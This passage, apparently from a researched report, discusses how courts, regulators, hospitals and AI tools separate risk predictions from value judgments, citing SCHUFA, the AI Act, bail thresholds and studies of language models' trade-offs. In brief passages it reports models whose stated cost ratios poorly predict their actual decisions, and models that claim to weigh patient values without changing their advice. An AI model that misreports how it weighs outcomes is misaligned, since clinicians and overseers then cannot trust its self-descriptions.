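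The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how its scoring worked, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know.

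The court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision, although SCHUFA estimated a probability and each bank chose how low a score it would accept. In that sense the banks made the value judgment, even if they made it once, in a lending policy, without considering this applicant. The court's purpose was to protect the people the score affects, so its ruling doesn't imply that SCHUFA decided how bad a default is.

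A score's legal status under this ruling depends on what its users do with it. According to a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023), the conclusion rests on the factual finding about how often low scores led to refusals. If banks had approved half of the low-scoring applicants, the result might have been different.

However, how often people override the score is a poor measure of whether they are exercising judgment. A bank whose staff approved a random third of low-scoring applicants would look less dependent on the score, even though nobody had thought about those applicants. A loan officer who considers each case carefully might agree with the score nearly every time because she has no better information and shares the bank's view of defaults.

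The ruling matters most for credit and hiring. It does not directly govern a risk score in a bail hearing, because a separate EU directive covers personal data that police and criminal courts use.

Article 22 was still in force in its original form in late 2026, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, partly so that companies could use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop these changes. The Council announced its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament did not yet have a position four days later, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month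 cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The Council and Parliament must agree on a text before it can become law.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a requirement that applies even when a human makes the final decision. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limitations, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include tools for recruitment and credit scoring, and some used by police and courts.

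These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. The duties will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For some other high-risk systems, they will apply from 2028.

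Article 14 addresses one weakness of the *Loomis* and SCHUFA rulings, since it concerns whether a person is equipped to disagree with a system, not just whether she listed other reasons or how often she departed from the score. But most of the abilities it describes help an overseer notice bad predictions. Because the article aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, she could also reverse a decision based on a correct prediction if the result would be unfair. But the article doesn't require anyone to tell her how to weigh one kind of error against another. Two loan officers at the same bank could both understand a credit score perfectly and have full authority to reject it, yet one could refuse applicants at a 10% risk of default and the other at 30%.

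## How can a workflow make the value judgment explicit?

Neither *Loomis* nor the EU's laws require a judge or a loan officer to state how much worse she considers one error than the other. An organisation can still ask for this by having one group estimate the facts and another state the values before anyone combines them. City officials, transplant regulators and doctors have tried versions of this.

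### How Denver chose a police bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They argued that a person hit by a round-nosed bullet could too often shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. A proposed city law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned the new bullets. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

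The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped the city to settle the dispute, and described how in the journal *Science* in 1976. As Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the two sides had been arguing about particular bullets, which mixed up what a police bullet should do with what each bullet actually does. Hammond and Adelman took these questions separately:

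1. They found out from the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. There were three things: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each of the three.
3. The policymakers had to decide how much each should count. They could not agree, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
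4. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings and the weights into a total for each bullet.

This produced a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police chief had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

The case is a weaker precedent for stating values than it first appears, because the policymakers never settled the weights. Equal weights were not neutral, because they gave about two-thirds of the total weight to how far a bullet penetrates. Injury and harm to bystanders were counted separately, although both depend on penetration and the experts' ratings for them were almost perfectly correlated.

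Suppose bullet A scores 90 out of 100 for stopping power and 50 for both kinds of safety, while bullet B scores 60 and 70. If the three scores are weighted equally, B has the higher average, 66.7 to 63.3. If the policymakers had listed safety only once, A would have had the higher average, 70 to 65.

Better information probably did more than the weights to settle the dispute. Stopping power turned out to depend on the width of the entry wound, not on penetration, so a bullet could be both more effective and less harmful than the old one. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some rival and so could not have won under any weights. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, 1992) argues that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary dispute. Much of the Denver dispute seems to have been unnecessary in this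 sense, but choosing among the remaining eight bullets still required a value judgment.

### Release matrices

The matrices that American counties attach to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) record some local value judgments before any defendant appears. Each matrix implies a relative weight for missed court dates and new arrests. Suppose people in one cell have a 30% chance of missing court and a 10% chance of a new arrest, while people in another have a 15% chance of missing court and a 20% chance of a new arrest. If officials think that both cells only just justify weekly check-ins, and that check-ins reduce both risks equally well, they are treating 15 points of missed-court risk as equal to 10 points of new-arrest risk. This implies that they consider a new arrest 1.5 times as bad as a missed court date.

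But a matrix shows only the conditions that officials chose. A reader can't tell whether they assigned strict supervision to a cell because they feared crime, because they overestimated what check-ins achieve, or because the county had spare staff. A county could solve this by publishing the exchange rate along with the matrix.

### The weights for allocating lungs

The American system for allocating donated lungs publishes its weights. From 2005 to 2023 it used the lung allocation score, which combined two predictions for each patient: W, the number of days the patient would live over the next year without a transplant, and P, the number of days the patient would live in the first year after one. Before rescaling, the score was P − 2W.

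| Patient | W (days without a transplant) | P (days with one) | Days gained (P − W) | Score (P − 2W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 150 | 130 | 110 |

The formula ranks patients by P − 2W, where W is the number of days a patient is predicted to live without a transplant and P is the number predicted with one. It subtracts W once to measure how much a transplant would help and a second time to give priority to people who would otherwise die soon. Because of the second subtraction, patient B ranks above patient A, even though A would gain more days from the lung. Doctors can test how accurate the predictions of W and P are, but those tests can't settle how many times to subtract W, which is a value judgment.

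In March 2023, a new score replaced the old one. It covers the first five years after the transplant instead of only the first year, and assigns up to 100 points.

| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or immune system | 15 |
| Practicality of getting the lung to the patient | 10 |
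| Having once been a living organ donor | 5 |

Someone who thinks the system favours children too much can cite the 20 points it gives them and propose another number. A hospital that thinks the score misrepresents its patient can ask a review board for an exception, so exceptions are also recorded.

Allocating lungs is easier than deciding on bail in one respect. Each lung will go to somebody, so the system only has to rank patients. A judge has no fixed number of people to release, so she also needs a threshold.

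### Patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options, gives the chance of each result and helps patients work out what matters to them. A 2024 Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues, covering 209 studies, found that people who used these aids knew more, had a more accurate idea of the risks and more often made choices that matched their values. This is the best evidence for any of these precedents, although most aids help patients reflect on their values without turning those values into a threshold.

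Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* for involving patients' values when doctors use AI. Showing patients a probability and a cutoff may not be enough to do this. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients discussed a tool that recommended a mental health referral if the risk of postpartum depression was above 30%. They had trouble understanding what the percentages meant in practice and why the cutoff was there. One had assumed that preventive treatment would start at 75% or 80%, and asked, "what about those people in the middle?"

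A doctor could explain the threshold by comparing the harms of the two possible errors. Using a 30% threshold means treating a missed case of depression as about 2.3 times as bad as a needless referral, and a patient can agree or disagree with that judgment.

### A workflow for one decision

These precedents suggest a workflow for decisions about individuals, such as whether to jail a man until trial because he might commit a serious assault:

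1. Officials choose the outcome to predict and state how good or bad each possible result is.
2. The judge states her threshold before she sees the score.
3. Court staff show her a calibrated probability without a recommendation.
4. If she departs from the threshold, she records one of two reasons: "the probability is wrong, because of this fact" or "the harms weigh differently here, for this reason".
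5. An auditor works out the cost ratios that her decisions imply.

Suppose officials have decided that releasing a man who then commits an assault is four times as bad as jailing one who would not have. The threshold for jailing is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The tool estimates this defendant's risk at 22%, so the judge would normally jail him. She then learns that he is the sole carer of two small children. She doesn't think this affects his risk, but she judges that jailing him needlessly would be 50% worse than usual. The threshold rises to 1.5/(1.5 + 4), or about 27%, and she releases him.

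| Entry | What the judge records |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Serious assault before trial |
| Usual cost ratio and threshold | 4 to 1, so 20% |
| Probability shown | 22% |
| Is the probability wrong? | No |
| Do the harms weigh differently? | Yes. He is the sole carer of two children, so needless detention is 1.5 times as bad as usual |
| Revised threshold | 27% |
| Decision | Release |

The decision hardly depends on the figure of 50%, which looks arbitrary. The threshold rises above 22% once the judge thinks the children make needless detention about 13% worse, so a colleague who thought they made it only 20% worse would also release him.

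The record also lets a reader find a mistake in her reasoning. She counted the harm to the children only when the jailed man would not have committed an assault, but they lose their carer either way. If she counts the same harm for every detention, the threshold rises to 30%. This doesn't change the decision here, but it would for a father with a 28% risk.

A judge who disputes the prediction should revise the probability and keep the threshold the same. For example, if the court's records attribute another man's assault conviction to the defendant, she might lower his probability to 12% and release him under the usual threshold of 20%. Sometimes the same fact affects both numbers. A father with no childcare might be more likely to miss court and also suffer more from jail. The judge should then revise both, so that anyone reading the record can see how much each change contributed to the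 decision.

### Choosing the outcome and the payoffs

The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness shows how much harm a badly chosen outcome can do. That is good evidence for choosing the outcome to predict deliberately, but there is less evidence that officials can agree on payoffs.

Hammond, Klitz and Cook (1977), in *How Systems Analysts Can Provide More Effective Assistance to the Policy Maker*, describe one method in detail. An analyst finds out which future conditions a policymaker cares about, such as how far the country depends on coal, nuclear power or imported oil, and what range of each is acceptable. From the policymaker's judgments of preference, the analyst then estimates a formula:

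J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

J is how much the policymaker likes a set of conditions, each x is one of the conditions, and each w is that condition's weight. A separate model predicts which conditions would follow from each policy, and a "policy consultant" links the two. Hammond and colleagues say the analyst needs to know the weights, not just which particular future someone prefers, to evaluate whatever future the policies would produce.

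Court officials could use the same method by judging a series of imaginary defendants. But Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it on three invented policymakers, so they showed how it works without testing whether real policymakers would accept the results. Denver's real policymakers could not agree on three weights, and a county in the same position might have to settle its weights by a vote.

Officials also need to assign a value to each of the four possible outcomes, not only the two errors, because counting the harm of jail to everyone detained would raise the usual threshold from 20% to 25%.

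### Setting the threshold before seeing the score

Indirect evidence supports setting the threshold before seeing the score. Green and Chen's experiment suggests that seeing a score can change how people weigh risk against other considerations, and the Texas jurors may have chosen a meaning for "likely" that fitted their verdicts. A threshold recorded before the judge sees the score can't be a reaction to it. But nobody appears to have tested whether recording a threshold first changes judges' decisions, or whether judges would stick to it.

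People may also find it hard to express their values as a percentage. A court could check a judge's threshold by separately asking her how much worse a bad release is than a needless jailing. If she says that she would jail people only above a 50% risk, but also that a bad release is ten times as bad as a needless jailing, she has contradicted herself, because that ratio implies a threshold of about 9%. She needs to change one of the two answers before she hears a case.

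For the reasons in the previous section, a public body should probably set the usual threshold for bail. The judge would confirm that she is applying it. For a biopsy, the doctor would ask the patient.

### Showing a probability without a recommendation

Albright's study of Kentucky supports leaving out the recommendation, because adding one changed bail decisions even when the scores stayed the same. Judges may have expected less blame for decisions that followed the recommendation.

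However, a threshold of 20% and a score of 22% together amount to an unstated recommendation to jail the man. A judge who follows an official threshold can also share the blame for a bad result with the officials who set it. Still, showing both numbers lets her see which one she disagrees with, whereas the word "detain" would combine them. Nobody has tested whether this makes judges more likely to think about the threshold or whether they would just check which number is larger.

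The court also has to check that the probabilities are calibrated for its own defendants.

### Recording the reason for a departure

Many organisations already ask for a reason when someone overrides a tool, but the answers often don't separate prediction from values. For example, a Kentucky judge could write "flight risk", which might mean that the judge thought the defendant was more likely to flee than his score indicated, or that the judge considered flight more serious than the legislature did.

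A study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives some reassurance that paperwork will not discourage good overrides. Workers there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on predictions of whether a child will be taken into care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of being taken into care scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

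A software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these with the scores that workers should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required approval. Most of the errors were small and the fault was not a planned experiment, but the approval requirement evidently didn't stop workers from overriding wrong scores.

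De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that workers who don't follow a score may still trust it. A worker might accept that a child's long-term risk is high but decline to open a case because of a recent investigation. A form that recorded the two kinds of reason separately would distinguish that worker from one who thought the score was wrong.

Separating the two kinds of departure is useful because they call for different responses. If judges keep writing that the tool misses the same fact, its builders can add that fact. If judges keep writing that jail is worse for sole carers, officials can set a separate threshold for sole carers. In Harris County, researchers used judges' written reasons to trace some unusual decisions to errors and gaps in the data. But the form that separates the two kinds of reason appears to be untested, and judges might often tick the wrong box.

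### Auditing the implied cost ratios

An auditor can infer a judge's threshold from her decisions. In this invented example, the judge has told the court that her threshold is 20%. The probabilities are the ones she recorded after making any corrections.

| Recorded probability of an assault | Defendants | Jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | 200 | 4 |
| 8% to 12% | 60 | 30 |
| 12% to 20% | 80 | 76 |
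| Above 20% | 60 | 59 |

The judge jails about half the people whose risk is around 10% and almost everyone above that, so her actual threshold is close to 10%. That implies she treats a mistaken release as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary detention (0.9/0.1), although her stated threshold implies a ratio of only 4 to 1. The auditor can't tell her which ratio is right, but she can now decide whether to defend 9 to 1 or release more people.

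The auditor has to use the probabilities that the judge recorded, not the tool's. If the judge had good reason to think that many of these defendants were more dangerous than their scores implied, using the tool's probabilities would make her look stricter than she is.

Her corrections need checking too. Suppose she released 100 people after lowering their probability from 30% to 15%. If she was right, about 15 of them should commit an assault, though chance could easily put the number anywhere from 8 to 22. If 30 do, the tool's estimate was better than hers. Because of selective labels, the auditor can't check the cases in which she raised the probability and jailed the defendant.

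An auditor can check whether a judge applied a value judgment consistently, even though outcomes can't show whether it was right. If the judge raised the threshold for one man because he was a sole carer, the judge should also have raised it for other sole carers.

It may take many cases to estimate how someone weighs several considerations. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 American doctors 50 invented dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor had to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. The researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated the patient's autonomy, the patient's interests, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They then estimated how much weight each doctor gave these four values. For 14 of the 25 doctors, the answers could not be statistically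 distinguished from those of someone who weighted the four values equally.

Some of those doctors may have weighed the values equally, but 50 decisions may also have been too few to reveal a difference, because different weights often produce similar choices. Dawes gives the example of two people who rank options using two unrelated qualities, X and Y. One counts Y twice as much as X, and the other does the reverse, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.80. An auditor would therefore need to find the cases where they disagree. A single threshold for a single risk is easier to estimate, which is a reason to begin an audit there.

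### What can go wrong

Judges may decide first and invent a reason afterwards. A judge who wants to release a man with a 22% risk can increase the weight she gives to his children until the threshold exceeds 22%. Officials could limit this by publishing standard adjustments, such as 1.5 for sole carers, and asking for a fuller explanation of anything larger. Judges may also have an incentive to describe doubtful predictions as value judgments, because an auditor can compare a prediction with what happened but nobody can prove a value judgment wrong.

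Value judgments can also disguise bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones. A judge with similar habits might ask about children only when she already sympathises with a defendant. If she releases every sole carer she has recorded, her decisions will look consistent. Pretrial staff could prevent this by asking every defendant the same questions before the hearing, so that an auditor can find the carers she overlooked.

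Risk estimates can look more precise than they are. If a 22% risk estimate comes from the records of 500 earlier defendants, the true figure could plausibly be from 18% to 26%, a range that includes a 20% threshold. Court staff should show that range. The judge could then record that the risk estimate alone doesn't decide the case, instead of treating a two-point difference as conclusive.

Some people will object to using numbers at all. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among departments, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after concluding that making the cuts by intuition was politically and ethically impossible.

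Time pressure is a more practical difficulty, because judges often decide on bail within a few minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people under time pressure rely too much on automated advice. Choosing payoffs and thresholds is slow, but officials can do it in advance. A court could also save time by asking for reasons only when a judge departs from the threshold, but busy judges would then have an incentive to follow it. It might be fairer to ask for a one-sentence reason in every case close to the threshold, whatever the decision.

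Some limits apply however the harms are weighed, so the workflow needs a yes-or-no question before the score appears, such as whether the law lets the court detain anyone on this charge. It also needs a way to reject forbidden reasons. If a judge wrote that the harm of jail matters less for defendants of a certain race, her value judgment would be explicit, but the court should still overrule it.

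### Value labels for clinical AI

This workflow depends on a tool that gives a probability. A doctor who asks a language model for advice usually gets a recommendation that already mixes predictions and values. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, proposes that such tools carry a label called Values In the Model. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the concern that some tools may put saving money first, while others favour patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment.

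The paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A model set up by a hospital that is paid for each procedure might recommend an MRI, while one set up by an insurer might recommend waiting. Neither recommendation would look suspicious, because a doctor could defend either on medical grounds.

Developers would supply part of the label by stating whether they had designed the model to take a particular point of view. The rest would come from testing the model on a library of cases in which values conflict, and comparing its answers with those of doctors, patients, insurers and others. In one such case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses oral supplements. Asked whether to feed her by tube against her will, 47% of clinicians gave priority to her autonomy and 53% to preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models were also divided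 on this question.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran a pilot study to see what such a label could include. Four models gave advice on a cancer case and a heart case, first with no information about the patient's preferences and then with one of 12 statements of those preferences, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own advice was, from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether the advice should become more or less aggressive.

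| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

A label could give the kind of information in the first column. But one rating per model might not be enough, because GPT-5.2's advice was more aggressive for the heart case (4) than for the cancer case (3).

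Every response indicated that the model had taken account of the patient's values, even when the advice didn't change. Basu sees this as a form of misalignment, but the evidence that the advice changed too little is weak. The averages include four statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, that Basu didn't expect to affect how aggressive the advice was, and a model that started at 2 could move down by only one point. The study used two cases, ran each combination once and relied on the models' ratings of themselves. Still, a doctor shouldn't treat a model's statement that it considered the patient's wishes as proof that they affected its advice.

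Basu also asked GPT-5.2 to report its usual values before giving advice, like a label written by the model. On the heart case, the number of changes in the expected direction rose from four out of eight to five, which could easily be due to chance.

In a larger test, Chandak and colleagues gave their 50 dilemmas to 12 language models, ten times each. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors had chosen the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. Most models' priorities were within the doctors' range, but a hospital that relied on one model would apply that model's priorities to all its patients.

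A label based on these tests would be open to dispute, because doctors disagree about which options promote a value. When other doctors labelled the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels, and most of the disagreements were about whether a value was at stake at all. Two experts could therefore see a model make the same choices and disagree about whether it favours autonomy.

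A label also can't show how much the values built into a model affected its advice in a particular case. Suppose a doctor knows that a model tends to favour aggressive treatment, and it recommends surgery for her patient. She can't tell from this whether the surgery is clearly worthwhile or whether a more cautious model might have advised against it. To find out, she would need the chance of each good and bad result with and without surgery, so that she and the patient could weigh them.

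## Can an algorithm supply the trade-offs as well?

A language model's advice can include a judgment about how much a risk matters, although people who defend human control over algorithms often say that an algorithm can only estimate the risk. A bare risk score does only that, but advice to someone with chest pain to go to hospital tonight implies that the chance of an emergency is high enough to justify the trip. It therefore implies a decision threshold and a weighting of missed emergencies against unnecessary trips, whether or not anyone chose them. People can specify these trade-offs, or a system can infer them from past decisions or absorb them in training.

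### Trade-offs that people specify

A hospital that considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless visit can build that ratio into a model. The model should then recommend a visit for any patient whose risk of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%.

People have specified trade-offs in much simpler tools too. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Hospitals use the estimate to decide who is eligible for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for whether the patient was Black, which was meant to make it more accurate. Major hospitals objected, partly because the adjustment could delay transplants for Black patients. A national task force then recommended an equation without race, to balance accuracy against equity, and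 people who disagree with that balance can see who chose it and why.

### Trade-offs inferred from past decisions

An algorithm can also infer people's trade-offs from their past decisions, as an auditor can infer a judge's threshold. But it may treat people's mistakes as evidence of what they value.

Suppose judges jail anyone they believe has more than a 25% risk of missing court. They think defendants from out of state have a 30% risk, but the true figure is 15%. An algorithm with accurate risk estimates will be trained on decisions in which judges jail outsiders at 15% risk and release local people at 20%. If it is built to assume that the judges predict accurately, it will infer that they object less to needlessly jailing an outsider than to needlessly jailing a local. It will then jail outsiders too, although the judges would have released them if they had known the true risk.

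Training a model on more of judges' past decisions won't correct a mistake that most judges share. Random errors are less of a problem because they tend to cancel out over many decisions. That may be why a model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to imitate New York judges chose whom to jail better than the judges did.

Prejudice doesn't cancel out either, so an algorithm trained on Virginia's sentences could learn to give Black defendants longer ones, as if that were one of the judges' legitimate priorities. Yu and colleagues warn that values inferred from the past may be out of date or "reflect pernicious societal biases".

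One way to reduce the problem is to learn from choices in which everyone has the same facts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used surveys that asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Further training on a small number of these answers brought language models' choices closer to the public's. But people may choose differently when the patients are real.

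### Trade-offs absorbed in training

A language model can also acquire trade-offs that nobody intended. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text. They then refine it using example answers written by people and people's rankings of the model's own answers. Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for this work when it built InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. If the contractors prefer answers that tell people to see a doctor, the model will become more cautious, even though nobody has mentioned a cost ratio.

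Instructions can change a model's advice again after training. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short but had no clear hormone deficiency. Growth hormone would mean years of daily injections, perhaps for little or no extra height. The researchers asked the model to write a letter in each of three roles.

| Role | Letter requested | Position taken in the letter |
|---|---|---|
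| Hormone specialist | Ask the insurer to approve treatment | Treat soon, because his bone age of 15 leaves little time |
| Insurance representative | Reply to the doctor's request | Refuse, because his bone age of 15 suggests normal growth |
| Parents | Discourage the boy from seeking treatment | Don't treat, because he has no deficiency and treatment has risks |

GPT-4 used the same bone age to support opposite conclusions. Whoever writes a model's instructions can therefore change its advice without changing any medical fact, and each version can look reasonable on its own. The result provides little evidence about GPT-4's usual priorities, because the instructions for the specialist and the parents stated which side to take.

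### Measuring the trade-offs in emergency triage

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured how models weigh missed emergencies against needless hospital visits. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three levels of reasoning effort. For each of 1,248 written cases, they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency department. They then calculated the relative weight of the two errors that best explained the model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated.

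When the researchers stated no priorities, every model gave more weight to missed emergencies, but the ratio varied widely. It even varied between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that turned up the reasoning effort to get better diagnoses could therefore change the value judgment without knowing it.

The researchers also told the models what ratio to use, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed these instructions closely over most of the range. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when they answered without reasoning.

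Yamin and colleagues use these results to explain a failure of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. An earlier study had found that the service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of other patients. Yamin and colleagues argue that the main problem was the trade-off between missed emergencies and needless referrals, not a lack of medical knowledge, because the models they tested ranked patients by risk very accurately (AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99). Telling GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

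That last detail partly counts against their explanation, because a lower threshold should also have produced more false alarms. If it didn't, the service must have been doing something worse than applying a high threshold consistently. Yamin and colleagues accept that a threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, and they couldn't test the original service because it is no longer available. The evidence is also narrow. Each case came in 16 versions, so the 64 clear emergencies apparently represent only four medical situations.

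Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a hospital can't simply set a model to act when its predicted probability is above 9%. Yamin and colleagues suggest that doctors review a sample of local cases and choose the threshold that produces the trade-off they want.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with clinicians on similar decisions. The models differed from one another, and several recommended self-care much less often than the clinicians did. If the clinicians were right, those models would send many people to appointments they didn't need.

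### Asking a model what its trade-offs are

Asking a model for its cost ratio would be simpler than inferring it from a thousand decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether the answer would be reliable. Models diagnosed patients in four settings, such as heart disease and fever in children, and could decline to decide. The table shows how many of their decisions fitted their stated costs and how many fitted the costs the researchers inferred.

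| Model | Decisions that fit the stated costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred weights have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Even so, a hospital that relied on GPT-5's own description of its trade-offs at minimal reasoning would have predicted only a quarter of the model's decisions. Models usually overstated how much weight they gave to missed diagnoses.

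The models' trade-offs also changed when the researchers added the correct probability of illness to the case. The models became less likely to defer, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Green and Chen similarly found that a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk, as well as how high they think it is. A model given a better prediction may therefore not apply the same values as before.

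### Kidneys and treatment dilemmas

Dickerson and colleagues compared language models' choices with the public's in 14 cases where two patients needed the same kidney. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as the public did. Their choices matched the public's less often when the patients differed in how many dependants they had. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o favoured patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but its choices differed from the public's when age and drinking varied too.

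The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6%. Even when Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip, the models rarely chose that option.

A later study by some of the same researchers found almost the opposite. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to allocate a kidney between a patient with no unhealthy habits and one whose drinking, smoking, drug use or diet might have contributed to the illness. The models held patients about as responsible for their habits as people did. The models' average rating was 4.43 out of 5, and people's was 4.42. Most people gave the kidney to the patient with healthier habits, but the models usually chose at random. Extended reasoning didn't bring the models' allocations any closer to the public's.

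The two studies used different models, and the later one drew attention to blame, which may be why randomness became so popular. A trade-off measured with one kind of question may not apply to another. The public's answer is also not necessarily right, since someone could reasonably hold that a smoker is responsible for smoking and still deserves an equal chance of a kidney.

Chandak and colleagues, whose treatment dilemmas appeared in the previous section, found that four of the 12 models they tested (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) were further from the doctors' average priorities than 95% of the individual doctors. These four models gave a patient's autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. The models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did.

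### Models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes, and the question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Versions of the case differed in whether the included precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and in whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. The defendant's attitude was meant to be legally irrelevant.

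GPT-4o followed precedent, and its decisions were not affected by sympathy for the defendant, much like those of law students. The judges were swayed by sympathy and showed no significant tendency to follow precedent. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The model's opinions mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation but dismissed it. Sympathy still had no detectable effect on its decisions, although the instruction made the effect of precedent disappear.

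*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary drafted by the language model Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, suggests that departing from strict rules may be an essential part of good judging. The experiment can't establish this. The judges upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured reversal, which is hard to explain as wisdom and may be due to the small sample. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A model trained on judges' opinions would therefore be unlikely to learn to value sympathy, while one trained on their decisions might learn this along with their mistakes.

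These results first appeared in January 2025, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Posner and Saran largely confirmed the results with several other models, but models that follow stated cost ratios closely might also respond better to an instruction about sympathy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models may sentence more accurately than people.

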